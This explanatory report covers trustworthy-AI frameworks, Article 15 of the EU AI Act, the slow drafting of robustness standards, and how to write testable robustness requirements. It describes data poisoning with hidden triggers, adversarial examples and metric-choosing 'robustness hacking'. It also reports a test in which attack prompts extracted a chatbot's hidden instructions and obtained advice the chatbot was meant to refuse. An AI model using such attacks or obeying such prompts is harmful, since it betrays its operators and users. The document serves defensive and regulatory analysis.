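# Trustworthy AI principles in practice: testing robustness and explanations, and detecting malicious data

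## What trustworthy AI means and the basic terms

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets a stated set of requirements, so that people have good grounds for relying on it. The phrase entered official language in 2019, when a European Commission expert group and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, each published principles under that name. Other organisations have since written their own lists, which differ in length and wording. Nearly all the lists include robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change or worsen; some form of explanation, so that people can find out how a system arrived at its output; and security against people who want to make it fail.

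Trust is an attitude people have toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. People can give or withhold trust for bad reasons. A doctor may rely on a poor diagnostic program because its screens look professional, or ignore a good one after a single mistake. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy if it upholds commitments tied to its intended use, such as accuracy and robustness over time, and its documentation spells out each commitment. This account is practical because an auditor can check written commitments.

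*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from RAi UK, Britain's national responsible-AI research network, reports broad consensus on the principles of trustworthy AI but persistent trouble putting them into daily practice. It also notes that trustworthiness has no universally accepted definition, which makes consistent evaluation hard.

### The European guidelines of 2019

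The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts appointed by the European Commission, presented the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. A December 2018 draft had received more than 500 comments. The guidelines have three layers, each more specific than the one above it.

Trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" here covers the system's social surroundings as well as its engineering.

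The next level down consists of four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The group uses "explicability" to mean being open about what a system does and, as far as possible, explaining why it made a given decision. The principles matter mainly as reasons for the more specific demands that follow. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a review of 183 publications, traces the demand for transparency and explanations to explicability, and the demand for robustness, accuracy and security to prevention of harm.

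The bottom layer holds seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The expert group's heading "technical robustness and safety" covers several properties that have little in common for a tester. The system should resist attack and have a fallback plan, meaning a safe course of action if something goes wrong, such as handing the case to a person. It should also be accurate, reliable across the range of inputs it will meet, and reproducible, so that a second team repeating a test under the same conditions gets the same result. A tester can express accuracy as a percentage, but a fallback plan has to be designed, built and rehearsed, and resistance to attack depends on how capable the attacker is.

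"Transparency" also combines several requirements. It includes traceability, which means keeping records of the data and steps that led to a decision. It includes giving explanations that suit the person receiving them. It also includes telling people plainly that they are dealing with an AI system and what that system can and cannot do.

The guidelines put data integrity, which an attacker damages by planting false training examples, under "privacy and data governance", where a security engineer might not look for it. They were voluntary, but the group issued a final self-assessment checklist in 2020, and EU lawmakers later drew on the same ideas for the AI Act.

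### The OECD principles and the NIST framework

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) appeared a month after the European guidelines and was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but adhering governments make a political commitment to it, and the OECD counts 47 adherents. Two of its five principles for trustworthy AI directly concern robustness, explanation and attack. Under "robustness, security and safety", a system should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Under "transparency and explainability", developers and operators should give people enough information to understand an output, where feasible and useful, and to challenge it if it harms them.

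Ministers revised the text in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that shows undesired behaviour. They also expanded the passage on traceability and moved it to the principle of accountability, whereas the European group had put traceability under transparency.

The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the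 others.

NIST, a measurement agency, also supplies definitions, many of them from international standards. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses its designers did not foresee. A resilient system can return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes resilience and adds the means to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks. NIST leaves the choice of metrics, and of the thresholds a system must reach, to human judgment in each setting.

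In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions are more likely to affect the material on fairness than the definitions of robustness or security.

The frameworks group the same concerns differently. The last row shows the grouping Kowald and colleagues chose for their review.

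| Source | Robustness | Explanation | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Technical robustness and safety | Transparency | Technical robustness and safety |
| OECD | Robustness, security and safety | Transparency and explainability | Robustness, security and safety |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Explainable and interpretable (apart from "accountable and transparent") | Secure and resilient |
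| Kowald and colleagues | Robustness and accuracy | Transparency and explainability | Privacy and security |

This can cause misunderstandings. Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that it has tested its software for robustness. If the supplier follows the NIST framework, it may have tested images from older scanners and other hospitals but no attacks, because the framework puts attacks under another heading. A buyer who has read the European guidelines could reasonably assume that the test included attacks. The boundary is not sharp even within the NIST framework, since NIST notes that resilience is related to robustness and extends to adversarial use.

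Some sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite ways. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, in the sense of what the output means to the person using it. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, use "interpretability" for how and "explainability" for why. They compare several frameworks, warn that similar terms can differ considerably in meaning, and advise using the definitions of the International Organization for Standardization. A reader who meets either word in a contract or a test report should check how it is defined there before relying on it.

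### Models, training and accuracy

The systems discussed here mostly use machine learning, so a few terms from that field are necessary. A *model* is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. The *input* is whatever the model receives for one case, expressed as numbers. A greyscale X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes a million brightness values, and a loan application might become thirty figures, such as income, debts and years in the current job. The model also contains numbers of its own, called *parameters*, which determine how the input affects the output. A model may have a few dozen parameters or many billions.

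*Training* is the process that sets the parameters. In its most common form, developers collect many past examples with the right answer for each, called a label. The training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The model picks up whatever patterns in the examples help to reduce the error, without anyone writing a rule such as "a white patch here means pneumonia". These may include accidental patterns or ones that somebody planted.

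A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "urgent" and "routine" for patients. Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 and compare it with a cut-off that people have chosen. Lowering the cut-off for "urgent" catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms about healthy ones.

With conventional software, a wrong answer means a bug. As Levene and colleagues point out, a program that sorts numbers into ascending order has only one correct result for any input. Developers don't expect a learned model to be right every time, so they measure its *accuracy*, the proportion of its decisions that are correct. They do this on test data, examples they kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them.

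Accuracy is easy to misread. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 50 show something urgent. A classifier finds 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 routine images, so it makes 930 correct decisions and its accuracy is 93%. A program that labels every image "routine" would have an accuracy of 95%, even though it misses every urgent patient. For this reason, NIST recommends that developers also look at false positives and false negatives, and that they consider breaking results down by segments of the data, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

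The test data also have to resemble the cases the system will handle, because an accuracy figure describes performance on only one set of examples. If the patients, the scanners or the economy then change, the figure may no longer hold, and the model will not produce a warning. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a *distribution shift*.

### Where malicious data enters

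Distribution shifts are usually unintentional, but malicious data comes from someone who wants the model to fail. Such data can enter at two points.

An attacker can act before training by adding or changing training examples, which can influence the model's parameters. This is data poisoning, a term the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) uses for the deliberate corruption of training data or user feedback. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or teach it a single hidden behaviour that ordinary testing will not reveal. Either way, the damage stays in the model until someone retrains or repairs it.

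The other point of attack is during use. The model is sound, but the attacker alters an input to get a wrong output, often so slightly that a person would notice nothing. The altered input is called an adversarial example. It affects only one decision, so the attacker has to alter another input to affect the next.

Before training, defenders have time but may have to search millions of examples for a handful of bad ones, while during use they have a single input to examine and perhaps a second to do it. Many developers retrain their models on data that comes in during use, so a false record that someone submits today can become a training example next month. An attacker with enough access can also tamper with the model's stored file without supplying any malicious data.

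Honest mistakes do not count as malicious data, even when they do the same harm. If a clerk mislabels a scan by accident, the record is identical to one that a saboteur mislabels on purpose, which is one reason malicious data is hard to detect.

### Two example systems

Later sections use two invented systems as examples. The first, an X-ray classifier, marks each new chest X-ray at a hospital as urgent or routine. A radiologist eventually reads every image but starts with the urgent ones, so the usual result of a missed urgent case is a delay, which can be fatal for a patient with a collapsed lung.

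The system's most likely problems don't involve an attacker. The hospital may buy a new scanner whose images are a little brighter, or the mix of patients may change. Ferrario describes a comparable case in which a classifier sorts emergency-department patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, and incoming patients no longer resemble the training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and changes how it produces explanations, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy holds steady, so a team monitoring only accuracy would see nothing wrong. But clinicians find that the explanations now merely mirror the model's outcomes and don't help them talk to families.

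Someone could also attack the X-ray classifier, though the motive is less obvious. A person with access to the hospital's network might alter an image to support an insurance claim. A contributor to a public X-ray collection that the developers use for training might add images with a small mark in one corner and the label "routine", so that the trained model ignores disease wherever the mark appears.

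The second system is a credit scorer. It uses an applicant's details to estimate the probability that they will repay a loan, and the lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off. Applicants have an obvious motive to attack the system, and they supply part of its input. They can overstate their income, or learn by repeated attempts which answers raise the score. A fraud ring could open many small accounts and repay them on time, so that the retrained model associates its members' profiles with reliability. Even without an attack, a model trained in good economic years may misjudge applicants in a recession.

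Explanations matter more for the credit scorer, because a rejected applicant may want to contest the decision and needs to know what it was based on. They can also help expose unfair treatment. Levene and colleagues give the example of a man and a woman whose salary, address and other details are identical, but only the man gets the loan.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists medical diagnostics and credit among the uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

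## How the principles became law and technical standards

Robustness was a heading in a set of voluntary guidelines in 2019. It will become a legal duty in December 2027 for any company that sells a credit scorer in the European Union, and in August 2028 for the maker of an X-ray classifier. The meaning of "robustness" narrowed as the guidelines were followed by a checklist, an article of law and a formal request for technical standards, which a committee is still writing.

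### From guidelines to a legal text

The European guidelines put ordinary reliability and resistance to attack under one heading, "technical robustness and safety". In July 2020 the same expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which turns each of the seven requirements into questions for developers to answer about their own systems. Under the robustness heading, developers have to say whether they have identified possible threats, such as design faults, technical faults and environmental hazards, and their likely consequences, and whether they have assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable. The examples include data poisoning and model evasion, which means using adversarial examples to get a wrong output.

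ALTAI has no pass mark, and a company doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside. A supplier can answer "yes" to the question about attacks whether it spent a year or an afternoon on the problem. The list helps a team find gaps in its own work, but a hospital can't use it to compare two suppliers.

The EU's AI Act separated accidents from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces this change through the drafts. A 2020 Commission white paper still listed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". In its first draft of the Act, in 2021, the Commission moved attacks to a separate term, cybersecurity, and the final Act kept the division. Recital 27, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's binding articles, keeps the older usage, in which "technical robustness" includes resistance to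 people who try to alter a system's use or performance. Where a lawyer draws the boundary therefore depends on whether they start from the recital or the article.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The X-ray classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The credit scorer is high-risk because the Act lists assessing creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must comply with the article.

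Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Article 15(4) covers accidental failures and Article 15(5) covers deliberate ones. The last row of the table gives the research field that Nolte and colleagues match to each.

| | Article 15(4) | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
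| Legal term | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| Cause of failure | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities |
| Level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Kind of measure | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Matters it names | Backup plans, feedback loops | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |
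| Research field | Robustness to noise and distribution shift | Adversarial robustness |

The division between Article 15(4) and Article 15(5) depends on intent. Article 15(4) covers a new scanner that brightens every X-ray, while Article 15(5) covers a fraudster who brightens one X-ray in the same way, even though the two files could be identical. The division still matters for testing because an attacker, unlike a scanner, searches for the alteration that does the most damage.

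The AI Act's separation of accidental faults from attacks fits badly with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems and people from cyberthreats, including accidental ones. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues take this as a sign that the broader definition may apply to the AI Act as well. If it does, an accidental fault falls under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs of Article 15, which require different levels of resilience.

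The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital components, provides another short cut to compliance. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that a system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, again only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. A declaration about passwords and software updates would therefore be no evidence that a classifier can withstand adversarial examples.

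The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental failures and "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read the wording on accidents as stricter, because a provider controls most accidental causes of failure but has less control over attackers, who keep adapting to new defences and whose attacks can't all be foreseen. The words alone could also support the opposite reading, since "resilient" without a qualifier sounds absolute and "as possible" sounds like a concession. But Article 15(5) supports Nolte and colleagues' reading by tying security measures to the circumstances and risks. The duty to be "as resilient as possible" is also limited, since Article 8(1) takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain.

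Researchers mostly test models, whereas Article 15 regulates systems. Besides its classifier, the X-ray system contains software that resizes images, a network link to the scanner and a screen that sorts the radiologist's list. A classifier that handles blurred images perfectly is no help if the resizing software cuts off the bottom of each lung. Article 15(5) lists training data, pre-trained components, the model and its inputs as separate targets for protection. Nolte and colleagues infer from this that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. The list is weak support for that inference, because the Act qualifies it with "where appropriate". Individual tests can also miss failures that arise between components, as the researchers acknowledge, so an auditor would want to test the whole system as well.

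The Act also lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, and that choice can change whether a system counts as robust. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on altered or shifted data, and a smaller drop means a more robust model. Suppose the classifier that found 40 of 50 urgent X-rays and wrongly flagged 60 of 950 routine ones, for an accuracy of 93%, is tested on images from a new scanner. It now finds 20 of the 50 urgent cases and wrongly flags 40 routine ones. Its accuracy is still 93%, so by that metric it is perfectly robust, but the share of urgent cases it catches has fallen from 80% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", which means selecting whichever metric makes the system look best, and want the standards to include guidance on how providers should choose.

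The requirement for consistent performance has similar gaps. An engineer could treat low variance in a metric over time as consistency, but some variation is unavoidable, and the Act sets no limit for it. The Act also does not define "lifecycle", which might mean only the years in service or also include the design phase.

Article 15(4) specifically addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives. For example, a lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A credit scorer that keeps learning from repayments therefore learns from a skewed sample, and each round of training can skew it further. The provision covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Feedback loops can also affect a scorer with fixed parameters if its decisions change how people borrow, and Nolte and colleagues think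 the general duty in Article 15(1) may apply there.

For attacks, the Act distinguishes AI-specific vulnerabilities from vulnerabilities in general but does not say how to tell them apart. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which fixed, human-written rules replace the model. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. Overstating income on a loan application could also work against fixed rules, so that weakness is not AI-specific. A fraud ring that repays small loans until the retrained model favours its members' profiles does exploit an AI-specific weakness, because fixed rules would not change in response to the repayments.

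The term "model flaws" in Article 15(5) has no settled meaning in machine learning, so a provider cannot be sure what it has to fix. The paragraph also calls only for technical solutions, although security depends on organisational matters too, such as who may edit the training data. Article 26(1) partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or lender, to take organisational measures.

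General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate rules. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for those with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing. Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make these models robust to accidents, and no explanation for the omission. They suggest it may stem from the complex political negotiations, particularly over general-purpose models, which the first draft of the Act did not cover. The omission matters less once a company builds the model into a high-risk system, because Article 15 then applies to the system. It is doubtful that "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15, because the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions of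 the Act each use a single word for both.

### How a standard gains legal force

Article 15 contains no test method and no numerical requirement. Since 1985, EU product legislation has stated the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which for the AI Act went to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, in May 2023. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) had already listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the areas to cover. In the adopted version, accuracy is item 6 and robustness is item 7, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts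 to join the work. By then, robustness was treated separately from both accuracy and protection against attacks.

JTC 21 then sends each draft out for public enquiry. Anyone from a member country may comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies vote on the text, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start from the assumption that the provider meets the corresponding legal requirements.

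*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. It still has to comply with the law, but it can choose not to use the standard and prove compliance another way. The presumption of conformity covers only the provisions of the Act that an annex to each standard matches to the standard's clauses, so a company may have the presumption for one article but not for another.

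### Where the robustness standard stands

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By that date, one harmonised standard for the Act existed and the rest were still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards, counts 35 documents in progress at JTC 21.

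The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a company organises its work on AI. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed to win the required level of approval at the public enquiry that closed in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved a final text in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Official Journal citation followed on 14 October, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). Smith (2025), in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It gives no such presumption for Article 15, so a supplier that followed EN 18286 fully could still have to show by its own methods that its X-ray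 classifier copes with a new scanner.

In May 2026, JTC 21 also publicly released a draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Later that month it released another on logging, which appears in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, followed in July.

Robustness has fallen behind them. In May 2025 it shared a project with accuracy, prEN 18229-2, which was part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". The entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, gives the subject as "Accuracy and robustness". A newer DIN entry for part 2 has the same title, but its abstract is about transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists part 2 as "Transparency", so the title in the German catalogue is probably out of date. Robustness is now part 5 and accuracy is part 4, separate projects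 that DIN dates from 4 August 2026. Neither entry lists a draft, though the drafters may be reusing text from the old part 2.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Recital 40 attributes the postponement to the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

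Even the new dates leave little time to finish a robustness standard. The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, and the citation came almost a year later. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to go out for enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready when the duty starts to apply to credit scorers. A draft approved at the first attempt could move faster. The Commission can also adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as a fallback. But a lender's supplier that has to design its tests now would be unwise to wait for either.

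The maker of the X-ray classifier has more time to comply and may face lighter requirements. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including those of Article 15, where existing product law already gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Products already on the market also keep a grace period. If the maker sells the first unit of a type and model before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If it retrains the software every few months, the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as such a change. Recital 39, which explains the grace period, does not settle this.

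The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so none were in preparation. It instead refers providers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Standards for AI can involve judgments about people's rights, so leaving them to engineers in a private committee may be more contentious than letting such a committee set the dimensions of a plug. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) refers to "broader discretionary choices" that CEN and CENELEC will have to make about the design and use of high-risk systems. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, was responding to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group.

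The group complained that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that *James Elliott Construction* (2016) makes harmonised standards part of EU law and that *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) makes them subject to openness and transparency. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. When the group had asked for the affiliations, the responsible Commission department said it held no documents showing them. That answer helps the group's case, because the Commission accepts that it has a duty of "detailed monitoring".

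In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the division of labour, arguing that standardisation is a private activity that works by consensus and that its own task is to make sure the result fits the law. It described controls at each stage. It writes the standardisation request, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they involve small firms and civil society. Seven of its officials had registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all existing drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and after citation the European Parliament or a member state can still object.

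Bisconti and Galisai also give a practical reason for shared standards. Without them, every provider would devise its own proof that a system is good enough, and assessors could not compare these proofs. Bisconti has an interest in such standards, since StandICT.eu names him as a chair in its entry on part 2 of the trustworthiness framework, but the argument holds for robustness. If two suppliers blur test images in different ways, a hospital cannot compare their results.

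Critics of the system do not necessarily want to abolish it. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC credits the system with more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades and accepts that they help keep harmful products off the market, but calls it "ill-equipped" for newer problems such as AI. Napolitano similarly argues that whoever interprets fairness in prEN 18283, a draft standard on bias that opened for public comment in October 2026, will in effect decide what compliance means.

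Leaving detail to specialists is easiest to justify for technical questions, such as how to simulate an ageing scanner. It is harder to justify for questions such as how many urgent patients a "robust" triage system may miss. Radiologists, patients and hospital managers have as much to contribute to that decision as software engineers, but they are less likely to have an employer who will pay for them to attend years of committee meetings.

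The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also urged it to use the means available to make the bodies' procedures more open. A press release two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), made the request public. How far the Commission can go is unclear. In an April letter, Anjinho (2026) had asked for a meeting to discuss whether it had any legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and the decision mentions only encouraging them.

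The United States took a different approach with the NIST framework, which comes from a public agency and is voluntary. Following it therefore gives no presumption of conformity, and there is no compliance date to postpone. The framework has been available since January 2023, while European providers are still waiting for a robustness standard. But because it sets no metrics or thresholds, two suppliers can both follow it and test for different things. A hospital can make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a purchase contract, but the two then have to agree on the tests and pass marks themselves.

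## What makes a requirement testable

A testable robustness claim states that a named system keeps a named behaviour, to a stated level, under stated conditions. If a hospital and a supplier agree only that "the X-ray classifier shall be robust", they cannot test the requirement because it does not specify the behaviour, level or conditions.

### The parts of a robustness claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a judgment on whether the available evidence supports a robustness claim. The auditor therefore has to know which system or component is under test, what behaviour it must keep, what disturbances it will face, how the test measures the behaviour and what result is good enough. The written claim should also state what access the auditor has, because that limits what the auditor can conclude.

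*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". "Of what" means the aspect of performance that must stay stable, which depends on which errors matter most. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may put up with false alerts. "To what" means the changes the system must withstand, which need to be stated more specifically than "dissimilar inputs".

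A requirement should also specify whether the output has to stay the same or stay correct. A credit scorer that gave every applicant the same score would be stable under any disturbance, but it couldn't distinguish good credit risks from bad ones.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much robustness tests can vary. Both used the same broad type of neural network and the same metric, AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate diseased from healthy cases. In the first, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Either team could have called its work a robustness test, but neither result shows how well a classifier would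 handle the kind of disturbance tested in the other study.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the context required these choices. The kidney-cancer classifier also had to handle data from a different source than its training data, and someone could alter a chest X-ray to support an insurance claim. Researchers can test the disturbances that interest them, but a provider has to justify leaving one out.

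The table fills in each part of a claim for the X-ray classifier.

| Part of the claim | X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Version 3.2 of the classifier, with the software that resizes its images |
| Behaviour that must hold | Urgent images go to the top of the radiologist's list, and few routine ones join them |
| Disturbance | A new scanner, model B, which supplied no training images; adult patients; no deliberate alterations |
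| Metric | Share of urgent images marked urgent, and share of routine images marked urgent |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 85% of the urgent images and at most 10% of the routine ones |
| Auditor's access | Can submit images, see the outputs and read the training records, but cannot inspect the model's parameters |

The hospital can test the requirement "The X-ray classifier shall be robust" once it is rewritten as "Version 3.2 of the classifier, with its resizing software, marks as urgent at least 85% of urgent X-rays and at most 10% of routine ones, for adult patients imaged with scanner model B."

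The acceptance criterion needs both percentages, because a program that marked every image urgent would meet the first one easily.

Robustness to deliberate alterations needs a separate claim that specifies a threat model instead of a scanner. For example, the attacker might be a hospital employee who wants an urgent image marked routine. The employee can edit stored images, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 2%, but can't see the model's parameters. The 85% figure for the new scanner wouldn't predict how well the model does against this attacker, who would look for the alteration most likely to succeed.

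Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the system, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The auditor in the table has black-box access and the training records, and can therefore check whether any test images were also training examples. With black-box access alone, the auditor would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that none were.

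### Setting a threshold when the law gives none

Article 15 of the AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, so the 85% in the table has to come from somewhere else. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a rule for deriving such a number. Their framework turns duties under the Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks, many of which run automatically before a new version of a system goes into use. For robustness, the threshold is:

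threshold = max(domain floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The claimed level is the performance the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is the largest drop from that level that the provider declares acceptable. The domain floor is a minimum that applies regardless of what the provider claims.

Suppose the supplier claims that its classifier catches 90% of urgent cases and declares a tolerated loss of five percentage points, while the floor for this kind of system is 80%. The threshold is then 85%, because the claim minus the tolerated loss is above the floor. If the supplier had claimed only 83%, the subtraction would give 78%, so the threshold would be the floor of 80%.

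The rule combines a relative limit with an absolute minimum. With only the relative limit, a poor system could pass by being equally poor on every scanner. With only the minimum, a system advertised at 90% could fall to 80% and still pass.

However, the provider controls two of the three inputs. A provider that claimed 85% for the same classifier would face a threshold of 0.80, so claiming lower performance makes the requirement easier to meet. Competition may discourage this, since hospitals prefer products with better figures, but a provider can also declare a larger tolerated loss, which buyers are less likely to notice. The floor is therefore the main protection, and it is the hardest number to justify. Paul and Nandy suggest taking it from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. A benchmark can show what current systems achieve, but not whether a hospital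 should accept a system that misses one urgent patient in five.

Paul and Nandy do not claim to remove this subjectivity, but their software records all three inputs and their sources with each result so an assessor can challenge them. In one of their two trials, they sent 200 attack prompts to a financial-advice chatbot. Of these, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to refuse. Both results failed the threshold, but the paper doesn't give the threshold's value or the inputs behind it, so readers can't challenge the verdict.

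### Whether a narrow pass is a pass

Suppose the auditor runs 400 urgent images from scanner model B through the system, and it marks 348 of them (87%) as urgent. This is above the 85% threshold, but the 400 images are only a sample of those the scanner will produce, and another 400 would probably give a slightly different figure.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence bound. A one-sided 95% lower bound is a figure calculated so that, if the auditor repeated the whole test many times, it would lie below the system's true rate in about 95% of the repetitions. For a measured rate *p* in *n* tests, a common approximation is:

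lower bound = *p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.87 and *n* = 400, the square root is about 0.0168. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.028, so the lower bound is about 0.842. The classifier therefore passes if "at least 85%" applies to the measured rate (the point estimate) and fails if it applies to the lower bound.

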